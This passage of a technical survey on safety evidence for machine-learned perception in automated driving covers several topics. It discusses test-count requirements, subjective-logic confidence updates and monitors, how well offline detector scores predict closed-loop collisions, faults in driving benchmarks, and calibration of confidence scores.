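Testing ten conditions separately against the sign detector's objective would take about 150,000 encounters. If each test allowed no failures, a component with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would have a 74% chance of passing any one test but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. The developer would have to allow some failures, which would require even longer tests.

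### Combining incomplete evidence

Because testing alone will usually fall short, Burton argues that a safety case also needs evidence about the model's known weaknesses and about the safeguards that catch its errors in service. The difficulty is to combine such different kinds of evidence. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose subjective logic, a method of calculating with claims that are partly uncertain. It describes the support for a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. If r test results support the claim and s contradict it, then

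$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a conventional starting weight for ignorance. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results come in.

Suppose one detector finds 46 of 48 pedestrians and another finds 956 of 998. Both have a recall of 95.8%.

| | 46 of 48 found | 956 of 998 found | 956 of 998, with doubts about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
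| Belief | 0.920 | 0.956 | 0.860 |
| Disbelief | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Uncertainty | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

Each set of three numbers corresponds to a beta distribution, which shows how probable each value of the true recall is. For the small test, there is a 5% chance that the true recall is below 88%, so the result only weakly supports a requirement of 90%. For the large test, there is a 5% chance that the true recall is below 95%.

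The last column shows the method's main advantage over a binomial test, which is that it can account for doubt about the test data. Herd and Burton point out that a score depends on the quality of the test data, and that judging this quality requires understanding the task and the conditions of use. They represent this with trust discounting. Suppose experts assign the claim "the test data represent the road" a belief of 0.9, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The developer multiplies the belief and disbelief values for the detector by 0.9, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. The uncertainty then stays at or above 0.1, however many images the developer collects from the same source.

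The method can also adjust the estimate for a measured weakness in the model. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a model has a measured recall of 98%. Allowing for measurement uncertainty gives a cautious estimate of 96%, and also accounting for the mismatch between the model's confidence scores and its accuracy lowers this to about 95%.

The weak point is the experts' choice of 0.9. Choosing 0.99 would have reduced the uncertainty from 0.102 to about 0.012, and no test result in the example supports one value over the other. The calculation makes this judgement visible, so an assessor can challenge it, but provides no evidence for it. The method also does not determine how good a detector needs to be. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to check a network against its safety requirements, but Pai objects that they do not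 explain how to derive the target values.

### Updating the argument during operation

A safety case can become outdated when roads, weather or the system itself change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can revise its belief in a claim while it is running. The method links the claim to a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity that signals a possible violation when it crosses a threshold. These indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

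Herd and colleagues use the example of a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, running in the CARLA simulator. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas above give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty by hand to reflect doubts about the data set.

While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks the detector in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor computes belief, disbelief and uncertainty values for each window and uses them to update the values for the claim. It first adds the new results to the earlier evidence, then penalizes violations by moving part of the belief in the claim to disbelief.

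The penalty lowers belief far more than the violations alone do. If three of the ten frames in a window are violations, the window's disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. Adding these ten results to the original 2,440 leaves belief at about 0.955, but the penalty then moves a quarter of that belief to disbelief, lowering belief to 0.716. Without the uncertainty added by hand, it would take almost 1,150 windows with no violations to bring belief back to 0.95.

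Herd and colleagues chose this behaviour so that a violation would have an immediate effect, but it means the result is no longer an estimate of recall. A detector that finds 95.66% of cones on average can occasionally miss half of them in one frame, so a violation does not prove the original claim false. The result works better as an alarm, and they suggest using it this way, for example by adding human oversight or collecting new training data when disbelief gets too high.

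In the simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Belief then slowly recovered. During a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced little evidence. Herd and colleagues show these results as graphs and do not test whether the updates would have prevented an accident.

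Three features of the experiment would cause problems on a real road. The simulator gives the monitor the position of every cone, whereas a real car would need another sensor or a later human check to discover a miss. The method also treats successive windows as independent, which makes uncertainty fall too fast when the same row of cones appears in many windows. Finally, a frame with no cones counts as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would strengthen the claim that the detector finds cones. Counting only the frames that contain cones would fix this.

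### Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, doubt that testing can support a safety claim about the most severe failures. They argue that repeated trials cannot in practice establish the probability of very rare events, and that there was not yet a way to link a network's error rate on a data set to its error rate in the real world. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF.

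A learning-theory bound that depends on the model's complexity illustrates the difficulty. For a network with a complexity of 100,000, the bound requires at least about 10¹⁵ training samples to guarantee that the error rate in service exceeds the training error rate by at most about 1 in 100,000.

This figure overstates how hard testing is. The bound starts from the score on the training data and has to hold for every network that the training could have produced. A developer who tests one finished network on new data needs only about 300,000 independent cases without an error to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000. It is still hard to get cases that are independent and representative, and to reach targets of a few failures in a billion hours.

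The number of failures per hour also depends on how often the network has to detect something. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. A target per hour therefore cannot be compared with a test score without an estimate of how often detections will be needed.

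Aviation engineers were dealing with very rare failures long before machine learning. They measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates in a fault tree. Delseny and colleagues note that these calculations usually do not include an estimate of uncertainty. Engineers compensate by making pessimistic assumptions, analysing the same system in several ways and revising the analysis after accidents.

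The same reasoning applies to redundant neural networks. Suppose two separate perception systems watch the lane, and the car is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, each system can fail up to about 6.9 times in 100,000 hours, and both will fail together in only about 4.7 of every billion hours. Testing each system for about 44,000 hours without a failure would then be enough, instead of 640 million.

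This reduction in testing holds only if the two systems fail independently. If just 1% of one system's failures also affected the other, the two would fail together almost 150 times as often as the target allows. To show that the second system almost never fails when the first does, a tester would need to observe about 44,000 failures of the first system. At one failure every 14,600 hours, that would take the same 640 million hours.

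The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design. Delseny and colleagues list several ways to make two networks differ, including different training data, model types, hardware and sensors. Two networks that share a camera can both fail in glare even if their training data had nothing in common. The working group adds that developers generally use machine learning for tasks that no other method does as well, so a good alternative is hard to find.

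Adding a sensor does not always add this kind of protection. SMIRK brakes only if both its radar and its camera model respond, so a miss by either one prevents braking.

The other response is to add a monitor, which checks whether the input resembles the training data or whether the output is plausible, and hands control to a simpler and better understood system if something looks wrong. A monitor that caught 99% of dangerous failures would let the network fail 100 times as often. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the monitor catches at least 99%, a developer would need 299 independent failures, all of them caught. A network that failed 100 times as often as the safety target allows would take about 640 million hours to produce that many.

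Developers can collect failures faster by causing them on purpose, for example by simulating glare or hiding lane markings. They then have to argue that the monitor would do as well on the failures that occur in service, including those nobody thought to simulate. Delseny and colleagues say that monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs or unusual activity inside a network are a research topic, with no guarantee of reliability.

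## Do better perception scores mean safer driving?

Developers can't test every new detector on the road for hundreds of millions of hours, but they can score it on recorded data in minutes. The score is useful safety evidence only if detectors with better scores also cause fewer accidents. Researchers check this by scoring several models offline and then running each one in a closed-loop test, where the car acts on the model's output. They compare the two sets of results with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 when the results, plotted against each other, lie on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Collisions should fall as scores rise, which makes the correlation negative, but researchers usually report it without the minus sign.

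### Early studies disagreed

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the earlier results. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's accuracy on recorded data and its driving in the simulator CARLA. Haq and colleagues studied a network that keeps a car in its lane and concluded that offline tests of steering predictions cannot be used for safety testing. A later replication with better methods found a closer match. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues again found almost no relation between accuracy on recorded data and driving, using the simulator nuPlan.

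Most of these studies scored how closely a model imitated a recorded driver's steering or path, which is a poor measure of driving skill. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a small network could match the best models at predicting the recorded path in nuScenes using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. The network received no images, so it could not have seen a pedestrian. This works partly because about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper on the iPad driving model.

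A detector's score measures whether the detector finds the objects a car must avoid, so that score could predict collisions even if imitation scores do not.

### Sixteen detectors in the same car

Schreier and colleagues tested this by changing only the detector in a simulated car. They trained eight lidar detectors of different designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 versions. The rest of the system was a tracker, a learned planner called PlanT and a controller. The CARLA simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

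| Offline score | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision, weighted for heading accuracy | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Change in the last point of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The last two rows are planner-centric measures. When near objects counted more, average precision's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell.

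The weak result for planner-centric measures is surprising, because they are meant to isolate the errors that matter for driving. It is possibly weak because Schreier and colleagues averaged the change in the planned path over every frame of a route. A missed pedestrian might change the plan for only a second, which would barely affect an average that includes thousands of harmless frames. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, the planner-centric metric described earlier, so their result does not rule out PKL as a useful measure.

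All of these correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice. Schreier and colleagues calculated each detector's offline scores from sensor data recorded during its own closed-loop drives, so the scores covered the same scenes in which its collisions happened. A developer normally has a fixed set of recordings from another car, which may not contain the situations that arise when a car drives with the new detector.

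### Twelve detectors in a car park

Liao and colleagues ran a smaller test of USC, their metric for whether a box covers the whole object as seen from the car. A simulated car drove itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. If the detector reported an object within braking range, the car braked fully. They varied the pedestrian, the timing and the light, and repeated the drive 100 times for each of 12 camera detectors.

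The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.814 for the average USC. NDS-USC, the average of NDS and the average USC, reached 0.925. The combination probably did best because missed pedestrians lower NDS but not USC.

The test favours USC in one respect. A detector that places objects too close to the car gets a high USC, and in this car park it also makes the car brake earlier, which prevents collisions. The test does not penalise needless braking. On a motorway, where needless braking can be fatal, the same detector might do worse.

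The 12 detectors are also closely related. Two are published models, and the other ten are retrained copies of one of them, PGD. Five of the copies were trained with an ordinary loss and five with the safety-oriented one. The correlation therefore mostly shows that USC can rank versions of the same network.

### Which differences survive?

With so few models, chance can change a correlation considerably. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a correlation r between n independent models, the usual approximation is

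$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

Applying it to the main coefficients gives these intervals:

| Test | Offline score | Correlation with collisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 16 detectors | Average precision | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| City driving, 16 detectors | NDS | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| City driving, 16 detectors | Distance-weighted average precision | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
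| City driving, 16 detectors | Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Car park, 12 detectors | mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| Car park, 12 detectors | NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

Every interval lies above zero, so better detectors did collide less in both tests. It is harder to say which score is best. Overlapping intervals do not settle this, because each study measured all its scores on the same detectors. Williams's test compares two correlations that share an outcome, but it also needs the correlation between the two scores, which neither paper gives. It is still possible to try every value that is mathematically possible:

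- The difference between average precision and NDS in city driving is only 0.004, far too small to mean anything.
- Distance weighting clearly improves on ordinary average precision only if the two scores have a correlation above about 0.96 with each other. That is plausible, but unknown.
- Distance-weighted average precision beats the planner-centric measure whatever the missing value is.
- NDS-USC clearly beats mAP only if the correlation between them is above about 0.71.

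Even these results are optimistic, because the analysis treats all the models as independent. If the two versions of each lidar detector count as one, the city test has eight models. The interval for average precision then widens to between 0.55 and 0.98, and it is no longer certain that distance weighting does better than the planner-centric measure. The retrained copies in the car-park test cause the same problem.

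The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in quality. Suppose the true relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and the correlation is 0.903. If the models' scores were spread half as widely, the correlation would be about 0.72, and with a quarter of the spread it would be about 0.47. The offline score will therefore be a weaker guide than the published figure suggests when a developer is choosing between two good detectors with similar scores.

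### From detectors to whole driving models

Many newer systems use one network to turn camera images into a planned path. Researchers often test these networks on the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive benchmarks.

NAVSIM uses recorded real driving. The model sees a scene once and plans four seconds ahead. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The resulting PDM score is

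$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C} + 5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure reduces the scene's score to zero. TTC checks that the car stays at least a second from a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies this as an open-loop test because the model gets no feedback and nothing in the scene reacts. The second version of NAVSIM adds a follow-up stage with artificial views that depend on where the first plan took the car.

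Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA. The model drives 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around a dangerous situation such as a vehicle cutting in. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models tested on both benchmarks. They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The intervals below are calculated from their figures with a version of the formula adapted for ranks.

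| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.83 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.45 | −0.41 to 0.89 |

The PDM score predicted the order of the models fairly well. The difference between the correlations for progress and the collision measure is barely significant (p just under 0.05), and it depends on one model, SafeDrive, which has the best collision measure but only the fifth-best driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for the collision measure rises to 0.67 and the difference is no longer significant.

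Six of the eight models also score nearly the same on the collision measure, between 98.1% and 98.6%. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 scenes, so that half-point range is about 60 scenes. The difference between 98.3% and 98.5% is about 24 scenes, which could easily be chance. A measure can't rank models that score this close together, however important it is for safety.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the older imitation scores. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, but the values in their table give −0.14. The interval around −0.14 runs from −0.81 to 0.69, so seven models are too few to tell whether path error is useless or fairly informative. Path error can mislead when comparing individual models. In Guo and colleagues' results, UniAD stayed closer to the expert driver's path than iPad did, with an average error of 0.73 metres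 against 0.97, but its driving score was lower, at 46 against 65.

### When a better collision score goes with worse driving

Guo and colleagues compared 20 versions of one driving model, iPad, all saved late in training. They scored each version offline and then ran it on Bench2Drive. Versions that made more progress offline drove better, but those with better offline scores for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe time to collision had lower driving scores and success rates.

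They suggest that the cause may be that traffic in their offline test is replayed, while vehicles in the closed-loop test react. Another cause may be that the versions hardly differ in true quality, since they come from the stable, late part of training. With 20 independent models, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relation, and versions from the same training run are not independent. Guo and colleagues show the coefficients only in a colour-coded chart.

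Wang and colleagues describe a contrary result from the car company Waymo. Within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell steadily as the open-loop loss fell. Those models were trained with widely varying amounts of data and computing power, which makes a real relation easier to detect.

### A driving score is not a safety score

A more basic limitation of the iPad and NAVSIM results is that they compare offline scores with a driving score, not with collisions. Bench2Drive, for example, ranks a car that hits a pedestrian and then completes its route (a score of 50) above one that stops safely after 45% of the same route and goes no further (a score of 45).

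This happens with real planners too. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that improves the path from a learned planner before the car follows it. On 36 routes, removing the part that rewards progress had these effects:

| | With progress term | Without progress term |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 63.6 | 53.1 |
| Share of route completed | 75.2% | 57.6% |
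| Collisions | 10 | 2 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 3.18 | 0.79 |

There were few collisions, but the version with the lower driving score had fewer, both in total and per kilometre, so a developer who chose by driving score would have picked the version that collided more.

Collision counts have the opposite weakness, because a car that gets stuck early has fewer chances to hit anything. Schreier and colleagues counted collisions across all routes without dividing by the distance driven. They note that distance weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes. The collision count's high correlation of 0.955 might therefore partly reflect cars that stop. A useful report gives both collisions per kilometre and the share of the route completed.

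The driving score mostly reflects route completion, so its low correlation with the NAVSIM collision measure does not show that avoiding collisions offline is unimportant for safety. Wang and colleagues found that the product of only two measures, drivable area and progress, predicts the driving score as well as the full PDM score does. The collision measure can therefore be left out without weakening the prediction, but this finding is also mostly about route completion.

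They attribute SafeDrive's low driving score to its caution, saying that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving with a factor of 0.70 each time. This conflicts with their own description of the data. Bench2Drive results exist under two sets of rules, and the rules used for the correlation exclude speed violations from the driving score. Caution could still lower the score if the car gets stuck, but they do not show that this happened to SafeDrive.

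### Faults in the closed-loop test itself

A closed-loop result is usually the standard against which researchers judge an offline score, but it can be wrong as well. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes ignores the model's steering and aims for the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. They switched this off and repeated a ten-route test:

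| Model | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, model always steers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | not applicable |

More than half of UniAD's score came from the controller. The last row shows a car that ignores its sensors, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the route. It scored within five points of two well-known models, so the driving score on these ten routes is weak evidence of whether a model can perceive its surroundings.

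The fault does not overturn the rank correlation of 0.90. UniAD had the lowest driving score of the eight models and would still rank last if the fault were corrected. SparseDriveV2, which had the highest score, does not use this controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not examine the other six models.

They also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, its correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The score divided each drive into one-second pieces, so every second that a stuck car stood still counted as comfortable. In the same data, the driving score had a correlation of 0.85 with speed relative to surrounding traffic, which again suggests that it rewards getting ahead of other cars.

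Random variation adds to these problems. According to Wang and colleagues, repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model differ by about five points. Most published scores come from a single run. Among their eight models, Hydra-MDP and WoTE are 1.8 points apart, and Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are 2.3 points apart, so either pair could swap order if the models were run again. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, compared two planners in closed loop, and their results were too close to rank them.

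### Why recorded and closed-loop tests disagree

Even without these faults, the two kinds of test would sometimes give different results. When a model is tested on a recording, its errors don't affect what it sees next. Suppose a model heads one degree to the left of its lane at 10 metres per second. Its four-second plan ends 0.7 metres off course, and the next recorded scene starts from the middle of the lane again. In a closed-loop test, the same error would take the car 3.5 metres off course in 20 seconds unless the model corrected itself. The model would also see the road from positions that were rare in its training data, where it may make larger errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery from a model's own mistakes among the things that path errors on recordings often fail to measure.

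A second difference is that recorded cars can't brake or swerve for the car under test. If the model slows down earlier than the original driver did, a recorded vehicle behind may drive into it. If the model cuts in front of a recorded vehicle, that vehicle may continue without trouble, although a real driver would have had to brake hard.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by rebuilding recorded scenes in simulation and running four driving models in them. Collisions that were not the model's fault occurred in 195 of 656 runs with replayed traffic, but in only 9 runs with traffic that reacted. The researchers also state in the abstract that replay misses collisions the model does cause, but that difference was not statistically significant. A simple rule assigned fault to the model unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

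Replay can still produce a sound ranking. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, compared the benchmark's score with closed-loop results in nuPlan and found that it matched them better than scores based on distance from the recorded path. Making the other vehicles in nuPlan react had little effect on the correlation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes the two-stage version, also found a strong correlation with nuPlan, especially for learned planners. In both cases, however, the offline and closed-loop scores measure similar things, such as collisions, progress and comfort, with similar formulas. That explains some of the agreement, and the agreement doesn't show that either score predicts accidents on a road.

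How a detector affects the car's behaviour also depends on the rest of the system. Schreier and colleagues used one planner throughout and warn that another might rely on different information about objects. Their car acted only on detections that had a confidence score above 0.3 and that the tracker had followed for four frames in a row. A system with a higher threshold or a slower tracker could respond differently to the same detector.

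### Ranking models and meeting a target

Suppose a future study solved all these problems and found a perfect correlation. It would still not show that any of the models was safe. Imagine three detectors:

| Detector | Recall | Collisions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8 |
| B | 90% | 4 |
| C | 95% | 2 |

The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is perfect and recall ranks the detectors correctly. If all three collided 100 times as often, the correlation would be the same. A safety target limits the number of collisions, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

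The line may not be reliable for setting a strict recall target. A limit of one collision per million kilometres would require a recall of 99.9975% if the line held that far, but none of the three detectors comes close to that value. The last few misses might cluster in long runs, as in the aircraft example, and cause more collisions than the line predicts.

Real correlations are also imperfect. With a correlation of 0.903, collision predictions based on the offline score are typically off by about 43% of the spread across models. Even at 0.955, they are off by 30%. This may be accurate enough to discard the worst candidates, but a developer who has to show that one model stays below a collision limit needs to know that model's own collision rate.

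The best current scores are far from the levels that safety targets require. SafeDrive's collision measure of 99.5% was the highest of the eight, which means the car caused a collision in roughly one scene in 200. At four seconds a scene, that is about one every 13 minutes. NAVSIM selects difficult scenes and its traffic cannot react, so this is not the rate on ordinary roads. But the lane-centring system described earlier must leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours, and a NAVSIM ranking cannot show whether a model is close to a rate that low.

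A closed-loop simulation could in principle measure the collision rate directly, but the studies here are much too short. Each detector in the city test drove about 54 kilometres, which took three days on one graphics card. The offline scores took four minutes. To show with 95% statistical confidence that a car has fewer than one collision per million kilometres, it would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a collision. That is 55,000 times as far and would take more than 450 years on the same card. Thousands of cards could shorten the wait, but the result would apply to the road only if the simulator reproduced real sensors, real traffic and the right mix of conditions.

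Liao and colleagues leave deriving a pass mark for USC to future work. Until someone can connect a score to a rate of harm, developers can use it to choose which detectors to test in closed loop, but they still need the requirements and test counts from the earlier sections to decide whether a detector is safe enough.

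## Measuring and correcting confidence scores

A benchmark score describes a model's average performance, but a car has to respond to one image at a time. Each prediction has a confidence score, and if these scores are calibrated, a designer can use them to calculate the risk of relying on any one prediction. Many networks' scores don't match their accuracy, but developers can measure the mismatch and often reduce it.

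### How a network produces a score

A classifier first calculates a number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z is the logit and k is one of the answers. Suppose the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "pedestrian", and its confidence score is the largest value, 0.844. The three values always add up to 1, as probabilities do, even if the picture shows a cow. But nothing in the formula makes them match how often the network is right.

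*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) separates uncertainty from the data, such as a noisy measurement, from uncertainty due to too little training data. Softmax scores mainly address the first kind, while dropout sampling and ensembles are meant to estimate the second.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. In dropout sampling, developers leave it on afterwards, run the same image through the network several times and average the results. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting values. If three members score an image 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 for "pedestrian", the average is 0.70, and the wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. Both methods multiply the computing time. The members of an ensemble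 usually learn from the same data, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

### Calibration is different from spotting errors

To measure calibration, a tester sorts predictions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence scores and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

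$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B is a bin, M the number of bins and n the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with only two different scores:

| Confidence score | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model is overconfident in both bins.

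A second model gives the same 1,000 answers, 780 of them correct, but scores every one at 0.78. Its ECE is a perfect 0, yet its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The first model's scores are less accurate as probabilities but more useful for identifying wrong answers, because 160 of its 220 wrong answers are in the low-confidence group.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a ranking measure, captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.71, and the second has 0.50, which is no better than chance.

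The Brier score responds to both properties. For the question of whether an answer is right, it is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The first model scores 0.156 and the second 0.172, so the model with the worse ECE has the better Brier score. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) breaks the score down into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Resolution is higher when confidence scores separate easy cases from hard ones, and reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. For the first model, the sum is 0.1716 − 0.0216 + 0.0055. Resolution and reliability are both 0 for the second model.

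A model can also lower its Brier score just by being right more often, so a tester needs the accuracy, the ECE and a ranking measure as well to tell what has improved. Calibration matters most when an engineer uses the confidence scores in a risk calculation, and ranking when the system only has to pick out its least reliable predictions.

### How the bins change the result

The ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a score of 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.88 and are right 98% of the time. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so the ECE is 0. Bins half as wide separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.10.

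Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each one contains few predictions and its accuracy varies by chance. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might make 1,000 predictions, all with scores very close to 0.9. If the tester sorts them into ten bins of 100, the ECE will be about 0.024 on average. With 100 bins of ten, it will be about 0.07, the same as for the overconfident model above. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins, the way the tester drew them and the number of predictions.

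The weighting can also hide a serious fault. If 9,900 predictions have a gap of 0.01 and 100 have a gap of 0.5, the ECE is only 0.015. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.5. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) also uses the average calibration error, which gives every bin the same weight and would be 0.255 here. Both measures are more sensitive to chance in small bins, so a tester should check how many predictions produced the gap.

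### Correcting the scores after training

Interest in correcting neural networks' confidence scores grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the more accurate networks of the time were often badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older and simpler design. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence, even if this makes its scores less accurate on new images.

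The developer fits the correction to data held back from training, because a network is usually right about its training images and high scores on them would look justified. The held-out data must also resemble the data the model will meet in use. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* with a detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Fitting the correction to COCO images reduced the detector's calibration error from 12.8% to 1.3%, but fitting it to images from another collection raised the error to 14.2%.

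Randomly splitting the frames of driving recordings would put near-identical frames of the same scene in both the calibration and test sets, which would make the correction look better than it is. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) avoids most of this overlap by splitting the nuScenes validation recordings in sequence, using the first 40% for calibration and the rest for testing.

The developer then chooses a method. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax step:

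$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. At T = 2, the pedestrian's score of 0.844 becomes 0.629. The developer chooses the T that gives the correct answers in the calibration data the highest overall probability. The order of the logits stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change.

If the overconfident model in the first table chooses between two answers, the best temperature is about 1.4. It lowers the score of 0.95 to 0.89 and the score of 0.70 to 0.65, and the ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.024. Some error remains because one temperature is used to correct two groups that need different corrections. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.71 and the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than before.

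More flexible methods include Platt scaling, which adds a shift to the temperature, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps. Isotonic regression can fit each part of the range separately, so it could correct both groups in the table exactly, but flexible methods need more data. In Guo and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%, and a method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised it to 25.5%.

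Developers can also train a network to give less extreme scores. Two large comparisons suggest that this is usually unnecessary if the scores are corrected afterwards. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found no training loss that consistently beat the standard one after correction. For detectors, Kuzucu and colleagues got an error of 0.9% with Platt scaling, compared with 8.7% for the best specially trained version.

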